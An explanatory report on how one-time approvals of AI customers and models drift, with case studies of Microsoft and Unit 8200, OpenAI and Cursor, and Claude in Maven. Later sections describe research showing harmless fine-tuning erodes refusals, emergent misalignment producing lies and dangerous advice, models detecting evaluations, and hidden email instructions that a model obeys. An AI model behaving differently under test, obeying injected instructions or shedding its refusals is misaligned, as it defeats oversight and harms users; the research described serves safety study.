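# One-time approval and continuing oversight of AI customers, models and deployments that change after approval

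## What does a one-time approval cover, and what can change afterwards?

Companies that supply artificial intelligence (AI) and the authorities that regulate it decide which customers may use a system and whether the system is fit for use. They make many of these decisions only once. For example, a cloud company accepts a customer at sign-up, a developer tests a model before releasing it, and an inspection body certifies a product before its sale. Each is a point-in-time check, which is a decision that a customer, model or deployment may proceed, based on the facts at that moment. A continuing obligation is a duty that lasts as long as the approval does, such as monitoring or regular review.

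A provider develops and supplies an AI system or model, and a deployer uses it in its own work. For example, a translation agency that pays for access to a language model is a deployer. Much of the difficulty of oversight comes from how little the two know about each other. The provider knows its model well but sees only part of what the agency does with it.

### What the checks rest on

Customer onboarding borrows know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking, where they began as a defence against money laundering and terrorist financing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes them as verifying who clients are and what they intend before granting access, and proposes them for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. The checks rely mostly on paperwork. For example, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* asks a business for its legal name, its address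 and an account of its activities or intended use, and sometimes for a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare the answers with official registers and run a risk screening. People who have to prove their own identity show a government-issued document.

For most access to Anthropic's models through Amazon's Bedrock service, customers must submit a form stating their company's name, website, industry and intended use, according to AWS's *Request access to models*. The customer submits it once per account, other accounts in the same organisation inherit it, and AWS grants access immediately. So a provider can check a customer's identity against documents, but it relies largely on the customer's own statement of intended use.

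In a safety evaluation before release, the developer, sometimes with outside testers, gives the model questions and tasks to learn what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, calls such evaluations valuable but limited. Most take place in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models have detected that they were being tested.

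Testing before approval can also miss failures because it samples a limited number of attempts. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a still untested method for authorising AI systems, and works through an invented case in which testers force sixty attempts at a forbidden action and none succeeds. The 95 per cent interval for the failure rate still extends to 6 per cent, because a system that fails that often would get through sixty independent attempts without a failure about one time in forty.

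Licensing and conformity assessment are legal forms of approval. A licence is an authority's permission to operate. A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements, and EU law requires it before anyone sells or uses the system. The evidence is technical documentation and test results. When an outside body does the assessment, its work includes testing, certification and inspection, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. EU law bases a system's risk class on its intended purpose, which is the use for which the provider supplies it. The approval also depends on that purpose, so an assessor who passes a system for one purpose has not examined it for another.

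### Where drift occurs

Drift is a change after approval that moves the risk away from what the checker assessed. A customer can keep its account while its owners and staff change. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where Anthropic does not offer its products, such as China, so a sale of shares can make an eligible customer ineligible. Stolen credentials also cause drift, because they give the thief access that was approved for someone else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that developers penalise customers who let unauthorised people into a registered account.

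A customer's use of an AI system can change after approval even if the customer stays the same. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that people adapt their behaviour to a system's outputs and find uses its developers never intended. This can happen without bad faith, because a tool that works well in one department tends to spread to the next, and nobody at the company thinks to check the new use against the one described on the sign-up form.

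Drift in the model often begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to change how the model behaves. Providers also replace and adjust models themselves. A product name such as "GPT-5" may point to different snapshots (fixed versions of a model) over time, so a customer who never changes a setting can end up with a different model from the one testers evaluated. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a served system that alters its behaviour without public disclosure tied to a named version and date. This includes an undisclosed adjustment to a safety classifier, the separate program that screens requests or answers, even if the underlying model stays the same.

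A model runs in a deployment, with tools, data, permissions and a certain number of users. Srivastava calls this whole assembly a configured system and argues that an approval should cover it rather than the model. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) describes how evidence about such a system goes out of date. The system's memory can fill with stale assumptions, the documents it retrieves can get worse, or the commands of a connected tool can change meaning, all without the system failing a release test.

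Wider use can also reveal faults that were too rare to appear in a pilot. If each use has an independent chance *p* of failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a pilot of 100 uses, but will appear about ten times on average in a service with 100,000 uses.

Finally, circumstances can change even when nothing covered by the approval does. Someone may publish a new way around a model's safeguards, or researchers may learn that a capability everyone thought harmless is useful for an attack. The risk is then higher even though the model hasn't changed since its release. Standards can change too. OpenAI gave individual members of Daybreak, its programme for trusted cybersecurity users, until 1 October 2026 to meet its account security requirements, including a hardware security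 key, or lose their access.

### What continuing obligations can notice

Continuous monitoring means automated checks on a running system that raise an alarm when a signal crosses a preset threshold. For a product already on the market, EU law uses the broader term post-market monitoring, which means collecting evidence on how the product behaves and how people use it. Continuous monitoring can catch things that show up in the logs, such as a jump in volume, a login from a new country or a new kind of request. It misses anything the logs don't record, as well as attacks for which nobody has yet written a detector. Srivastava adds that an absence of alarms does not show that the safeguards work, and so recommends regular drills in which testers force a failure.

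Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after answering them. It can still screen each request as it comes in, but it cannot go back over six months of traffic to find out when the customer's use began to change.

A scheduled review is a reassessment at a fixed interval, whether or not anyone knows of a change. A reviewer who compares the current system with the approval file can find gradual changes that never crossed a threshold on any one day. But a change made the day after an annual review can go unreviewed for a year, and one that begins and ends between two reviews may never be found.

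Reassessment after a trigger is quicker. A trigger is a defined event or measured threshold that requires someone to review an approval, such as a new model version or a serious incident. In EU law, one trigger for high-risk systems is a "substantial modification", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines, in essence, as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Triggers work only for events that someone has listed in advance and that someone notices when they happen.

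They also have trouble with small changes that add up. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) considers a system that its developer assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and gives new tools throughout February. If the developer judges each change immaterial on its own, it never reassesses the system, even though the combined change may be large. Srivastava's method has the same gap, and he advises organisations to set a limit on accumulated change. However, a practitioner quoted in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) warned against reassessing after every minor change, and the paper limits reassessment to changes that could materially affect the original conclusion. What counts as material is unsettled, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, find no consensus on how large a change in capability should reopen a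 certificate.

Reporting duties can reveal facts that the provider's logs don't show, such as a customer's change of ownership or harm to a hospital patient. They depend on the knowledge and honesty of whoever must report. Withdrawing approval doesn't itself detect anything, but without it the other obligations have no consequence. For example, OpenAI can withdraw an individual's Daybreak approval if they switch off the required account security. Even after restoring the settings, they must verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success.

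These obligations complement one another because the things they cover change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues propose examining a company's governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the served model's behaviour continuously. They also propose that each certificate state the conditions it depends on, so that if one changes, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed it. This seems the most useful part of their proposal, because without a written list of assumptions a reviewer has nothing to compare the present with.

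### An invented case: the translation firm

Suppose a small firm signs up with a provider to translate product manuals. The firm's paperwork is in order, the stated use is harmless, and the model has passed its safety evaluation. Translating manuals is not a high-risk use, so nobody has to carry out a conformity assessment. Over the next eighteen months, the firm makes four changes.

| Step | What drifts | What would notice it | What would miss it |
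|---|---|---|---|
| The firm fine-tunes the model on its archive of old translations | Model | A trigger on fine-tuning, if the training runs on the provider's servers | The pre-release evaluation, which covered the original snapshot |
| It connects the model to company email, to read and to send | Deployment | A duty to report new tools; monitoring, if the tool's commands pass through the provider | The onboarding file, which lists no tools |
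| Another company buys the firm | Customer | A duty to report new owners; a scheduled review that consults the company register again | Monitoring of prompts, since the traffic looks the same |
| It starts screening asylum interviews for a public authority, flagging accounts that seem inconsistent | Use | Monitoring that compares traffic with the declared use; a conformity assessment before the authority uses the system | Filters for abusive content, since the transcripts contain nothing forbidden |

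The last step carries the most risk and is the easiest to overlook. Interview transcripts in several languages look much like a translation firm's work, so a provider that searches only for weapons or fraud will miss the change. Yet the legal position is now different. The European Commission lists four high-risk uses of AI in migration, asylum and border control, where the people affected are often vulnerable and depend on the authority's decisions.

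The timing of the annual review also matters. If it falls just before the sale, the reviewer sees a translation firm with an email connection and the same owners as before, and may well renew the approval.

### Drift, concealment and missed risk

A provider that discovers the asylum work in month eighteen will probably call it drift, but it may be wrong, because two other failures look the same to an outsider.

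The firm may have planned the asylum work from the beginning and written "product manuals" on the form because that answer attracts no questions. In that case, the approval rested on a false statement, not on a use that later changed. Sending the firm the same questionnaire every year will produce the same false answer, so the approver needs evidence that does not come from the customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a "business reality check", in which the exporter or cloud company compares a customer's declared use and line of business with registry filings, annual reports and financial statements. The check could apply only above a certain volume of computing power to limit the burden, but it could then miss some of the most dangerous work, including weapons development, which may not need an exceptional amount.

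The fault may also lie in the first check, even if the firm told the truth and has changed nothing. For example, the model might garble safety warnings in a language that no evaluator tested. That risk existed on the day of approval, and a competent tester could have found it. Every other customer who translates into that language has the same problem, so the provider has to repair the test and then revisit all the approvals that relied on it, rather than just watch this one firm more closely.

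Drift, concealment and missed risk differ in the state of the file on the day of approval. In drift, the file was accurate but circumstances changed afterwards, so only a later review could have helped. In concealment the file was false, and in a missed risk it was incomplete. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for revocable certificates, distinguishes some of these cases by listing changes beyond a system's approved scope and inaccurate or incomplete evidence as separate grounds for withdrawal.

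The line between a missed risk and later drift is hardest to draw when knowledge changes. For example, attackers may discover how to hide instructions in an email so that the firm's model obeys them. The weakness was in the model all along, which suggests a missed risk. But if nobody could reasonably have known to test for it, it is fairer to call it drift in the surroundings. Hindsight makes almost any failure look foreseeable, so a provider needs a dated record of what its evaluators knew and what they tried.

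Customers who did nothing wrong can lose access because a provider's check was faulty. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue, one of the programme's access tiers. It removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised, and invited their holders to apply again under the current requirements.

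## How have approved customers and uses become high-risk?

The best publicly documented case of an approved customer becoming high-risk is the Israeli military's use of Microsoft services. The case mainly involves ordinary cloud storage, along with AI services such as translation, and the public record runs from a first meeting in 2021 to new company rules in 2026. Two other cases involve language models directly. OpenAI moved to cut off the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX bought its maker, and the US military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude inside a targeting system called Maven.

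### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli military. Its commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021, according to an investigation by the Guardian and two partner outlets, summarised in *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press story on SecurityWeek. From 2022 the unit reportedly stored intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to intelligence sources cited in Berger's *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (2025), the unit had concluded that its own infrastructure could not hold an entire population's calls. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) adds that the unit had a customised, segregated area within Azure. Microsoft says that nobody told Nadella what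 kind of data the unit planned to store there.

Leaked Microsoft documents reportedly indicate that servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with a smaller amount in Ireland, though it is unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Calcalist's *Microsoft cuts off Israel’s Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations* puts the intercepted calls at 8,000 terabytes. Both figures can be right because the larger one covers all kinds of military data.

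Intelligence sources told the Guardian that officers used the stored calls to prepare airstrikes and identify targets during the Gaza offensive. The Associated Press had reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then checked the results against its own AI targeting systems. One of these systems, called Lavender, scored people from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The military says such systems help analysts and do not replace human decisions. Even if humans make the decisions, a bad translation could do serious harm, which is not true of most work customers give a translation service.

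The same Associated Press investigation drew on internal Microsoft data showing that the military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that several Azure subscriptions belonged to Unit 8200. So Microsoft had records of who the customer was and how much its use had grown. Yet Microsoft attributes its first review to employees' concerns and media reports, and does not mention the increase.

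Microsoft (2025) published the result of that review on 15 May 2025. The company had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm. It reported finding no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms. Fortune noted that Microsoft did not name the firm or release the firm's report.

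Microsoft said it cannot see software that customers run on their own servers, or the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. These limits do not explain the result, because the calls were reportedly stored in Microsoft's own data centres in Europe.

The Guardian published its account on 6 August 2025, less than three months after Microsoft had reported finding nothing. On 15 August Microsoft announced another review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consultancy. The company called the new allegations precise and said its standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

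On 25 September, Microsoft announced a partial cut-off of the ministry's services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff, the company's president, Brad Smith, explained that the reviewers had not opened any of the ministry's content, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions, including some for cloud storage and AI services.

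Both reviews relied on Microsoft's internal documents but reached different conclusions, most likely because they asked different questions. In May the company asked broadly whether its technology had harmed people or whether the ministry had broken its terms, which bills and emails rarely settle. In August the reviewers had a specific practice and location to look into, and could use a storage bill as evidence. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

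The evidence is still incomplete because nobody at Microsoft or Covington ever looked at the data. The company acted on a strong inference from who was storing data, how much and where, together with what journalists' sources had said about the contents. SecurityWeek reported that the review had found use in breach of Microsoft's terms, but Smith's message refers only to evidence supporting elements of the reporting.

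The action seems to have had little effect on the surveillance itself. According to Berger, Israeli military officials told local media that Unit 8200 had expected the move and backed up its data, and that the military's operational capabilities were undamaged. The officials had an interest in saying so, but other reporting fits their account. The Decoder reports that the Guardian later found the data appeared to have left the country soon after its August story, and that the Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon Web Services. If that is right, the seven weeks between publication and cut-off gave the unit time to move its data.

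Microsoft also declined to tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Most of Microsoft's business with the military continued. Hossam Nasr, a former employee who organised protests against the contract, called the cut-off a significant win but pointed out that it covered only a few services for one unit.

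In May 2026 Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left after an investigation by the company's global leadership. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that company investigators had examined whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance division reportedly left too, and Microsoft France temporarily took over management of Microsoft Israel.

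Microsoft said on 4 June 2026 that the Covington inquiry was complete and its factual findings had not changed. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) describes the new controls. Microsoft will examine national security contracts more closely before signing them, tighten oversight of employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments, train staff on acceptable use and expand the channels for reporting concerns, including anonymously. It has also promised periodic reviews, especially when political conditions, the scope of a project or outside circumstances change.

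That last promise comes closest to a trigger for reassessment, but accounts of it differ. The list that accompanies Davies and Abraham describes reviews of Microsoft's acceptable-use and national security policies, with stronger continuing checks in conflict zones. Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* describes periodic reviews of whether customers comply with the policy. Only reviews of customers could have found the calls, because Microsoft's policy already banned mass surveillance and a review of the policy itself in 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

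The unit reportedly began storing calls in 2022, well before the war, in an area of Azure set apart for it, so the sensitive use did not grow out of a harmless one. If the unit misled Microsoft about what it would store, this was concealment. If staff in Israel knew and headquarters did not ask, it was a missed risk within the company. The published findings do not show which happened. For Microsoft as a whole, missed risk seems the better description, because when an interception unit requested a large segregated store, the company should have asked what would go into it. There was also drift, as use soared after October 2023.

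### OpenAI and Cursor

The Cursor case is simpler because the change was public and had a clear date. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, offered its users OpenAI's models under a custom contract for nearly four years. On 14 August 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker. By then SpaceX also owned xAI, which develops the Grok models that compete with OpenAI's.

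Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end the contract and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said its experience with Musk's companies meant it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The press report OpenAI linked to for the admission is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

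OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel only within a limited time after a change of control, so it had to decide whether to cancel based on a prediction, before the new owner had done much with the product. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of anything. It also said that the capabilities of Astra, its next model, made the company more accountable for how customers used the model.

The notice caused less disruption than its wording suggests. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed and kept existing models running in the meantime, although it withheld future ones. Developers could also have kept using its models in the editor after the shutoff by paying OpenAI directly for access. That exception fits poorly with the stated worry, since prompts and answers would still have passed through software that SpaceX owned. Perhaps OpenAI was mainly concerned about supplying its models in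 bulk. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share of its users' traffic at about 5 per cent, according to Digital Matters' blog post *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026). He had reason to play down the loss, and no independent figure is public.

On 12 November OpenAI extended the deadline and did not cut anyone off. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool gained access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the deal strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies made it possible. *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026), a Reuters report published by Deccan Chronicle,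 also describes the deal as a reversal of the August plan.

This was drift in the customer, and it was very easy to notice. The contract gave OpenAI a fixed period to make a decision after a change of owner, and OpenAI did so within fourteen days of the sale. A buyer that wanted to hide its ownership would not announce a $60 billion purchase, which is why ownership checks in banking have to identify who actually controls an account. The only restriction that took effect seems to have been a refusal to supply new models for a little over three months. OpenAI says it obtained better safeguards in exchange, but it has not described them in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether they would prevent distillation.

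### Claude in the Maven targeting system

Maven, supplied by the contractor Palantir, combines large amounts of military data to help commanders decide what to strike. In *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business notes that Palantir uses some of Anthropic's technology. The institute says that Anthropic has set some limits on what its models may do, but that supplying companies such as Palantir still links Anthropic to armed conflict.

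The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had released no findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

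Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision on a strike. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. A supplier can know from a contract or a system's design that a person is supposed to approve each strike, but it would need the military's records to know what that person saw on the screen or how long they looked at it.

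Anthropic and the Pentagon also openly disputed usage terms that year. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, arguing that the law and the chain of command, not a supplier's policy, should govern military operations. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable to direct weapons without a human, and that the law had not kept up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

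Each side had a reasonable point about who should decide, but the Minab question would have remained unanswered under either set of terms. If a person approved the strike, the ban on fully autonomous weapons did not apply to it. If nobody did, Anthropic would have had to learn this from the customer it was supposed to be holding to the ban. Microsoft could examine its own storage bills, but a model supplier whose product runs inside another company's system, on a military network, may have much less to examine.

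The case fits the three categories poorly. The customer was a military from the start, so military use was expected, and nothing public suggests concealment. The outbreak of war changed the conditions of use, the number of decisions and the harm an error could cause, so the case was partly drift. It is unknown whether Claude contributed to any particular failure, so it would be wrong to count Minab as a proven harm of an approved AI use.

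### The cases compared

| | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | OpenAI and Cursor | Claude in Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known at approval | A military customer on standard commercial terms; Microsoft says its chief executive did not know what data the unit would store | An independent coding-tool company with a custom contract | A military customer, reached through another company's system |
| What changed | Reported storage of intercepted calls from 2022; a sharp rise in use after October 2023 | SpaceX bought the company on 14 August 2026 | War with Iran began on 28 February 2026 |
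| Who noticed | Journalists and their sources, after employees had raised concerns | Everyone, because the sale was public | Journalists reported Claude's presence; Anthropic's chief executive did not know its role |
| Time from change to action | About three years from the first reported storage; 50 days from the Guardian's report | 14 days to give notice; OpenAI never carried out the full cut-off | No action to date from, since Claude's role is unknown |
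| What the action achieved | Microsoft stopped supplying some services; the unit had reportedly already backed up or moved its data | A new agreement with stronger protections, according to OpenAI | Nothing to assess |
| Type | Missed risk, possibly with concealment, then drift | Drift in the customer | Drift in the surroundings, as far as anyone outside can tell |

Microsoft acted more slowly than OpenAI in large part because the information it needed was harder to get. OpenAI needed only news reports and its own contract. Microsoft had to find out how a customer was using storage that Microsoft had promised not to inspect, and it relied on a leak to do so.

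### Why three cases cannot give a rate

Cases like these are not enough to estimate how often approved customers become high-risk. If providers have approved *N* customers, a share *q* of them later becomes high-risk, and outsiders learn of a share *d* of those, the number of known cases will be about *N* × *q* × *d*. Three known cases could mean six in total if half come to light, or 3,000 if one in a thousand does. The known cases alone cannot show which total is closer, because *d* also depends on how many cases remain unknown.

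Even the number of approvals is hard to determine. The Israeli military alone held hundreds of Azure subscriptions. Microsoft's case is a few failures among hundreds of approvals if each subscription counts separately, or one failure in one approval if Israel's defense ministry counts as a single customer.

The known cases also give a skewed picture of who finds problems. A provider that catches a small customer breaking the rules can close the account without any press coverage, while a newspaper may spend months on a large military customer that the provider's monitoring missed. The Microsoft case, in which journalists were prominent, therefore does not show that journalists usually do better than a provider's staff. Public cases lean towards famous companies and customers with employees willing to talk, and a little-known firm with few staff is much less likely to produce a leak.

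Estimates of how long problems take to surface have a similar bias. About three years passed between the first reported storage of calls and the Guardian's story. A list made in 2026 omits problems that began in 2022 and take six years to surface, so its average delay will tend to be too short.

A single case can refute a general claim, and the events of May 2025 are evidence against the claim that standard terms and a careful internal review will reliably expose a prohibited use. Estimating a rate would require drawing a random sample of approved customers and examining all of them equally closely, including those nobody has complained about.

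### The objection to a power to cut customers off

A provider that can withdraw approval can also use that power against a competitor or a political opponent and cite safety as the reason. The Cursor case raises this suspicion. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, a competitor to OpenAI's models built with SpaceX's AI business. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* treated the decision as an escalation of the feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company and lost in May 2026.

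Anthropic chose to keep supplying Cursor after the same sale. Its co-founder Tom Brown said on the evening of OpenAI's announcement that Anthropic would keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, Digital Matters reports. So the sale did not force a supplier to leave, though Anthropic had a commercial interest in staying while a rival withdrew. OpenAI's concern did have some basis, because it could point to a broken contract and an admission under oath, which is better evidence than most providers will have about a customer's new owner.

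The December agreement is consistent with both readings. A company would restore access after getting better protections if it was worried about misuse, or after getting better terms if it was using safety as leverage. Outsiders can't tell which motive the company had without the text of the agreement, and quite possibly it had both.

The stakes are higher when the customer is a government. Berger warns that if companies often cut off security agencies whose data they hold, other countries will become wary of relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones. He also asks where companies would draw the line, since one that objects to mass surveillance on its cloud might equally object to the same agency's use of Word or Excel. He suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in such decisions, but cautions that its involvement could bring hasty restrictions.

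Yet Berger also gives the strongest reason for letting companies keep the power. Courts in many democracies defer to the executive on national security, and few government bodies are likely to second-guess an intelligence service in wartime, so a supplier may be the only outsider able to refuse. Smith argued more modestly that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and like any company decides what to sell and to whom. This is fair for most products but less convincing when a customer cannot easily replace the service, though Unit 8200 apparently could.

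A company that cuts off a customer on its own can usually do little more than end its own involvement, because the customer can turn to other suppliers. This makes a cut-off less open to abuse but also less useful. Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres in Israel under Nimbus, a government programme designed to keep state and security data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. Israeli defence units have since moved much of their cloud work to these companies, Globes reported, and the ministry wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

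Some features of a decision that make abuse less likely can be checked by outsiders. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance predated the dispute and, according to Smith, applies in every country. The company disabled particular services and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. It was less open about its evidence, since the public has seen only a summary. OpenAI's contract gave it the right to cancel, and it gave as much notice as it could, but its test was whether it had confidence in the new owner, which is hard for anyone else to check or for a customer to satisfy. Anthropic's published limit on ownership by companies from unsupported countries is cruder, but a customer can work out before a sale whether it will lose access.

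## Does an approved model stay the same after fine-tuning and updates?

A model can stop matching its safety evaluation even if the customer and the use stay as approved. The customer may fine-tune it, or the provider may change what it serves under the same name. Fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless. Outsiders can't easily trace changes the provider makes.

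### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

A language model picks up most of its knowledge, including knowledge of harmful subjects, early in training. Developers later teach it to refuse dangerous requests by showing it example refusals or rewarding answers that people prefer. This training changes how the model responds to requests for harmful knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place.

Fine-tuning then adjusts the same internal weights. If every new example shows a helpful answer to an ordinary request, the training pushes the model towards complying, and no examples teach it to refuse. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) suggested two reasons why safety weakens: new training may overwrite what the model learned earlier, and helpfulness and harmlessness are already in tension.

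Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for where inside a model refusals fail. They took a model with extra safety training and fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples. When it was then given a harmful request, the internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up larger. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 per cent of the original margin in favour of refusing. So the fine-tuned model could apparently still detect a harmful request, but its last layers no longer turned that into a refusal.

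A simpler test supports the same conclusion. The researchers made the fine-tuned model begin each answer with an apology, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled fell from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent without any further training. In a version with less safety training, the share fell only from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent. Researchers still disagree about how cleanly safety can be separated from a model's other abilities. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that could not cleanly separate them, which would make it harder to protect safety while training other abilities.

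### How much safety models lose

Qi and colleagues reported the first result of this kind. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, with one pass through each. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers with the worst score.

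Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, with only 100 training examples and five passes through them.

| Study | Model | Harmless training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
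| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 Alpaca examples | 7.3% | 63.6% |

Guo and colleagues made more passes over the training data and used a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the model more. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates generally do more damage, so the higher figures in 2026 do not show that newer models are more fragile. A customer who fine-tunes carelessly may still choose such settings.

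General ability suffered less than safety. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent, a much smaller drop than in its refusals. A customer who only checks whether the model still does its job could easily miss the loss of safety. Choosing the training examples carefully did not prevent this. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 examples that should have conflicted least with safety training, and Llama-3.1-8B still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

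Other researchers have found much smaller effects. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned four small open models on tasks such as school mathematics and science questions, and tested them with 1,840 unsafe requests. Safety usually fell in the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, both eight-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, one smaller model was safer, and only the smallest had become more harmful on average.

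Part of the difference may come from the training method. The Canadian team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Guo and colleagues also found that LoRA protected Llama-3.1-8B after 100 examples, when it gave harmful answers 2.4 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 44.8 per cent after 5,000 examples. So LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. The tasks also differed, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues show that the choice of test questions and automated judge can change the conclusion.

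Fine-tuning has also had mixed effects on the safety of released models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical fine-tunes with the general models they came from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. Nobody can therefore tell from the subject of the data alone whether fine-tuning will make a model less safe.

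Training methods designed to protect refusals can help. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary LoRA training on mathematics problems substantially reduced safety in two models, while its own method preserved much more of it and achieved competitive results on the mathematics. A small number of refusal examples can also repair the damage, at least by the usual measure. Guo and colleagues needed 10 to bring harmful answers back to zero after the 100-example training, and 50 after training on 5,000 examples. They tested only mid-sized open models, so it remains unclear whether the largest systems behave the same way.

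### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, and it can also make the model give harmful or false answers to ordinary questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code that the user hadn't requested and wasn't warned about. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

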